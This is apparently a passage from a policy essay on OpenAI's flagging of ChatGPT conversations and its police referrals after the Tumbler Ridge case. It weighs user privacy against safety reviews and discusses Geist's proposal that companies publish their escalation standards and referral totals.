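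A single case can widen monitoring, as the Canadian government's first reaction shows. In March 2026, Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Such a review might find another serious threat, but it would also subject everyone flagged by mistake to a second examination.

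Privacy is a weaker objection to responses that involve no other person. Software can show a helpline number, for example, without anyone reading the conversation. Human review needs a stronger justification, and a police referral needs a stronger one still. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's staff had already read the shooter's conversations. Not calling the police spared the shooter an investigation, but it did not protect the privacy of the many other people whose messages OpenAI scans.

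Geist would begin by requiring companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of their disclosures to police. OpenAI now describes its criteria in general terms. On its transparency page, it also publishes the number of requests it receives from governments, including 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, but not the number of referrals it makes on its own initiative. Without that number, and some indication of how many referrals were justified, neither Parliament nor OpenAI's users can tell whether the company reports too many people or too few.
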